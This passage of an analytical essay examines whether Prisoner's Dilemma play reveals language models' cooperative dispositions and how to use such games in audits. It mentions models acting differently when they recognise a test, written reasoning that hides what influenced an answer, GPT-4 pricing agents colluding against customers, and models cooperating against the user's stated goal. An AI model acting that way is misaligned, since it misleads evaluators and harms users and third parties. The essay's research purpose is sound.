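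The researchers describe the cause of cooperation in large models as a "word-triggered circuit", which goes beyond their evidence. They could control the choice by intervening inside the model only in the smallest one, which usually defects. Their other results also show that the word alone does not sustain cooperation. When a larger model played the smallest one in the named game, both soon settled into defection, and the published averages imply that the larger model cooperated in at most about 6% of rounds. The word may have encouraged it to start cooperating, but whether it continued depended on its partner's moves.

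A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whatever the game. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A table of points and an anonymous partner look much more like an experiment than real use. If models treat others better when they suspect a test, none of the disguises described so far would reveal it, because the game would still look like a test.

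A result still has some value when the model recognises the game. Barrie and Törnberg point out that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games, and call this a human form of data leakage. We would still say that these students are really choosing, but we would hesitate to use their answers in class to predict how they would treat a colleague.

### Can the model's own reasons settle the matter?

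Payne and Alloui-Cros think the reasons a model writes are part of how it decides. Their prompt asked for reasoning before the move, so the model could use what it had written. De Melo and colleagues warn that explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, and Fontana and colleagues regard a requested explanation as only a "retrospective justification".

Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the OpenAI models retaliated after 76.2% of defections when their reasoning considered the opponent's behaviour, and never when it didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the "never" is based on about 23 cases and may partly result from how the reasons were coded. Two language models did the coding, and one of them counted any reference to the opponent's past moves as considering its behaviour. An OpenAI model that explained its retaliation by citing the opponent's defection would therefore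 almost always be coded as having considered the opponent's behaviour.

In one match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated throughout, although its opponent had just defected, and then it cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this mistake as evidence that the model's reasoning guided its move, because a model that had decided first and then made up a reason would more likely have defected. But the model may have been GPT-4o mini, one of the two OpenAI models that played at that match's termination probability, and GPT-4o mini cooperated after 18.5% of the rounds in which an opponent exploited it. A decision to cooperate would not have been very unusual, and the model could have invented a friendly history to justify it.

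However, in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with very short matches, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end and gave this as a reason to cooperate and build trust. They call this almost a non sequitur. The model mentioned the fact that should have decided its move but doesn't seem to have used it.

Written reasoning can change a model's move. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked their models to reason step by step in the named game, Llama 3 70B went from full cooperation to almost none, and the two Qwen models' average cooperation rates fell to at most about 22% and 15%. However, the prompt also gave mutual defection as the equilibrium, and the researchers removed that sentence only in games played without reasoning. The models may therefore have been reasoning their way to an answer that the prompt had supplied.

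A model's reasoning can affect its move and still leave out other influences on that move. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. But the result explains how Payne and Alloui-Cros and their critics could both be right. A model's reasoning may help to produce its move without mentioning, for instance, that the word "cooperate" made one option more attractive.

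Experimenters can test whether a model's stated reason affected its choice by editing that reason. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that Gemini would probably have defected in one of the very short matches if it had not miscalculated how long the match would last. Experimenters could correct the number in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there, many times. If it usually defects after this correction but not after a change to an irrelevant sentence, the number influenced its choice.

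### Does play in the game carry over to other situations?

The evidence from people is mixed. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people for *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and to do so again in the same kinds of games about four months later. Their choices also correlated with their self-reported conduct and their effort on a task that helped others, but not with their willingness to punish people who break norms. Retaliation may therefore be a separate trait, which a single score for how "social" a player is would hide.

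In a harder test, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared people's choices in several games with how they acted when they had a chance to help somebody outside the laboratory, and with what they said they had done in the past. Their choices in the games explained both poorly. The two studies are compatible, since a person can behave consistently across similar games and still behave differently in daily life. Small changes to a game can also affect how people play. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) notes that people are less generous when the rules also allow them to take money.

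A model's moves in one game may not show how it would act in another. The three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested always cooperated in the named game but cooperated in only a minority of rounds in the random social dilemmas. The smallest model almost never cooperated in the named game but did so in 95% of rounds in one of the random ones. De Melo and colleagues note that their scripted opponents followed fixed rules, whereas real partners adapt, and that their results may not hold for other wordings, languages or cultures.

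Nobody appears to have published a study that links a model's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma to its conduct in realistic agent tasks. Such a study would need tasks with the same conflict of interest but no payoff table. For example, two agents might share a computing budget over many jobs, where each could finish its own job sooner by taking more than its share. The researcher would rank the models by how they treat a partner in each setting and check whether the rankings agree.

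The study would also need many models. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 25, the number Affonso tested, about 0.40. The true thresholds are higher, because models from the same company resemble each other and so aren't fully independent. Until someone does such a study, using a model's cooperation rate in the game to predict how it will behave at work is guesswork.

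### Is more cooperation better?

Fontana and colleagues treat the high cooperation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as a sign of "favorable alignment with positive values". They think Llama 3's approach could be an advantage in competition but a disadvantage for alignment. They had told all three models to collect as many points as possible, and the opponents could not respond to cooperation, so every cooperative move went against the instruction. If cooperation is taken as a sign of alignment, a model can look better aligned because it ignores what its user asked for.

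When a model acting for a user cooperates with a defector, it gives away the user's points. If it cooperates for 100 rounds with a constant defector, the user gets nothing and the defector gets 500 points, whereas defecting would have earned each side 100. Such generosity also rewards defection, which may encourage more of it. Payne and Alloui-Cros saw a mild version of this when GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation in very short matches and died out.

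Cooperation can also harm people who are not in the game. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the players are two suspects who cooperate by keeping silent. If they are guilty, their success is bad for everyone else. Two competing shops setting prices can face the same dilemma. Suppose each shop earns 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low prices, but if one undercuts the other, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Their customers gain 10 when both prices are low and only 4 when both are high. If the shops cooperate by charging high prices, their combined earnings rise from 2 to 6, but the total for shops and customers falls from 12 to 10. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

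The usual cooperation rate can't distinguish helpful cooperation from collusion, because the payoffs leave out third parties, such as the customers of colluding firms. An experimenter can include a third party by comparing two versions of the prompt, one with the standard game and one adding that a third person loses 6 points whenever both players cooperate. A model disposed to help people in general should cooperate less in the second version, while one disposed to help only its partner, or to maximise its own score, should play the same in both.

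A developer should want a model that cooperates with willing partners, stops when somebody exploits it and refuses to join a partner against outsiders. Such a model may well have a lower cooperation rate than one that cooperates with everybody.

### The case for using the game in audits

Fontana and colleagues want games like this to become repeatable tests of whether a model follows desired principles of cooperation. De Melo and colleagues call for standard cooperation benchmarks, comparable to those for safety and capability, to help developers choose models and support regulation. An auditor can do much of this testing without knowing why a model cooperates.

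Exploitability is the clearest example of what the moves can show without revealing a model's motives. If a model always cooperates in the last round and its partner takes advantage, the model loses the same number of points whether it was being fair or had forgotten that the game was ending. This risk is worth testing directly before a company lets the model negotiate repeated contracts, and the game shows what to look for.

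Auditors also need to notice when a new version of a model behaves differently from the last. Affonso designed a set of 38 games that others could rerun on each new release to track these changes. Suppose a model's cooperation with a generous partner drops from 95% to 60% after an update, with the same prompts, scripts and settings. The drop doesn't show how the model will treat a real supplier, but it gives the auditor a good reason to find out before anyone relies on the model. Few other tests of social behaviour are as easy to repeat while also recording every choice and providing a known best reply and decades of human results for comparison.

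A bad result can be more informative than a good one, because passing shows only that a model can protect its interests in one of the simplest settings. If a model told to collect points still cooperates after 50 rounds with a constant defector, there is reason to doubt that it will protect its user's interests in a negotiation where nobody states the payoffs and the other side may lie.

The main threat to such audits is that models will learn the test. Once a benchmark is public, it can end up in training text, and developers can train their models to do well on it. Auditors could keep part of the test private and generate new labels and payoffs for each audit, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did for their random games. The new payoffs should keep the gains from defecting in about the same proportion as the public ones. If a model then cooperates in 95% of rounds in the public version and 40%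 in the private one, the auditor should disregard the public result when deciding how to use the model.
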